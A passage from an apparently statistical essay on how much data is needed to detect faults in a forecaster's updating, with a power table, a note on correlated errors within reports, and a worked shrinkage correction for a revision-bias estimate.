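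The next table shows roughly how much data each test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fault at the 5% significance level. The times are based on four reports a year and, for the second test, one new question a year.

| Test | Fault | Data needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on revisions | b = 0.37, other errors half as scattered as revisions | 15 reports | 4 years |
| Errors on revisions | b = 0.37, other errors twice as scattered | 230 reports | 57 years |
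| Movement | 50% too much | 24 settled questions | 24 years |
| Movement | 20% too much | 150 settled questions | 150 years |
| Scores | True errors twice as large as stated | 8 reports | 2 years |
| Scores | True errors 1.29 times as large | 60 reports | 15 years |

Only large faults in a forecaster's updating will be detectable within a few years, and by then the developer may have changed its definitions and the forecaster may have changed methods. The forecaster can collect data faster by predicting several figures in each report, but errors within the same report are correlated. With the earlier correlation of 0.6, five figures from each of eight reports would give 40 scores, with about as much information as 12 independent scores.

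Questions on unrelated subjects help more, especially ones that close within weeks, if the forecaster updates on them in the same way. Comparing many people also helps show who updates better. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is suited to this comparison because it surveys the same experts repeatedly. It can't replace more reports, because everyone on the panel faces the same surprises.

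A weak test can still justify a small correction, with the gain calculated as for any noisy measurement. If a forecaster thinks that b usually lies within about 0.3 of zero, the measured 0.37, with a standard error of 0.21, gets a gain of 0.67. The new estimate of b is 0.25, so the forecaster would make future revisions a quarter larger. Since the movement test points weakly the other way, this forecaster might reasonably make them only a tenth larger.
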